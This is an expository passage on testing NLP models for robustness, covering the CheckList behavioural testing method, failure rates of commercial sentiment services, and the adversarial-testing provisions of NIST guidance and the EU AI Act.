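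Some defences fail at any level of attack. In 2020, Morris and colleagues tested an adversarially trained sentiment classifier that was less accurate than the ordinary one both on unaltered text and under HotFlip, so it had no break-even point against that attack.

### Behavioural testing with CheckList

Many failures don't require an attacker. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for finding ordinary weaknesses in language models. It borrows from behavioural testing, in which software engineers check what a program does without looking at how it works inside. The tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as understanding negation or coping with typos, and then tests each one in up to three ways:

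- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. A sentiment classifier should rate "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another's.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint shouldn't make it more positive.

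The second and third types don't require anyone to label the original texts, because they only compare the answers before and after the change. With templates, a tester can easily create hundreds of sentences, for example by varying the negation, verb and noun in "I didn't love the food".

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. The table shows how often each service failed.

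| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple positive or negative sentence | Minimum functionality | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | Minimum functionality | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
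| Random link or username added | Invariance | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Different place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Negative phrase added | Directional expectation | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Failure rates on individual tests show which weaknesses to fix, which a single accuracy figure can't. BERT, for instance, scored 91.5% on film reviews that contained negation, yet failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end. Reviews usually contain other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can often get them right without understanding the negation. The published failure rates aren't overall error rates, because the researchers chose to publish tests with high failure rates.

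The method also helped Microsoft's sentiment team find many bugs that public benchmarks, the team's own tests and customer reports had missed. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20. In a separate experiment, 18 people with some experience in the field spent two hours testing BERT on another task. Those who used the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither. The participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a person who hadn't written any of the tests gave nearly identical ratings.

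CheckList doesn't measure how well a system resists a determined attacker, and Ribeiro and colleagues say it can't be used directly for worst-case security problems. Its typo test swaps only one random pair of letters in each tweet, so Amazon's 10.4% failure rate could be far below the share of tweets in which at least one swap would cause a failure.

A worst-case search finds an input that makes the system fail, but one successful attack may not reveal whether the cause was a misspelling, a misunderstood negation or an unfamiliar name. The results also depend on how good the search was, whereas developers can compare the results of a fixed set of behavioural tests from one version to the next.

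The two methods can use the same examples. A tester can record both the average failure rate over all the variations of a sentence and the share of sentences for which any variation fails, as RobTest does. Behavioural tests would also suit search engines and voice assistants. A ranker's score shouldn't rise when someone adds an irrelevant sentence, and a voice assistant should send parcels for "fifteen Oak Street" and "fifty Oak Street" to different addresses.

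### What NIST and the EU ask for

The 2025 report on adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines terms and classifies attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues intended to inform later standards and practical guides. It doesn't set a test that products must pass, and an announcement circulated by Auburn University describes it as voluntary guidance. The report can help a company that makes search or voice products define an attacker.

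Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets legal requirements only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. When those rules take effect, such systems will need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of attack attempts.

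The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. It doesn't include ordinary web search, spam filtering or general voice assistants. A speech system that helped decide which emergency calls to answer first could fall under the robustness requirements in Article 15, while the same technology in a kitchen speaker normally wouldn't.

Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These companies must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The duty can cover the large language model behind an AI search engine or voice assistant. But it concerns only large-scale risks, so a company could meet it without testing whether a planted page changes a shopping recommendation or whether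 a misheard number sends a parcel to the wrong house.

The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires large search engines to assess systemic risks, including how deliberate manipulation of their service affects those risks. It doesn't prescribe a robustness test either.
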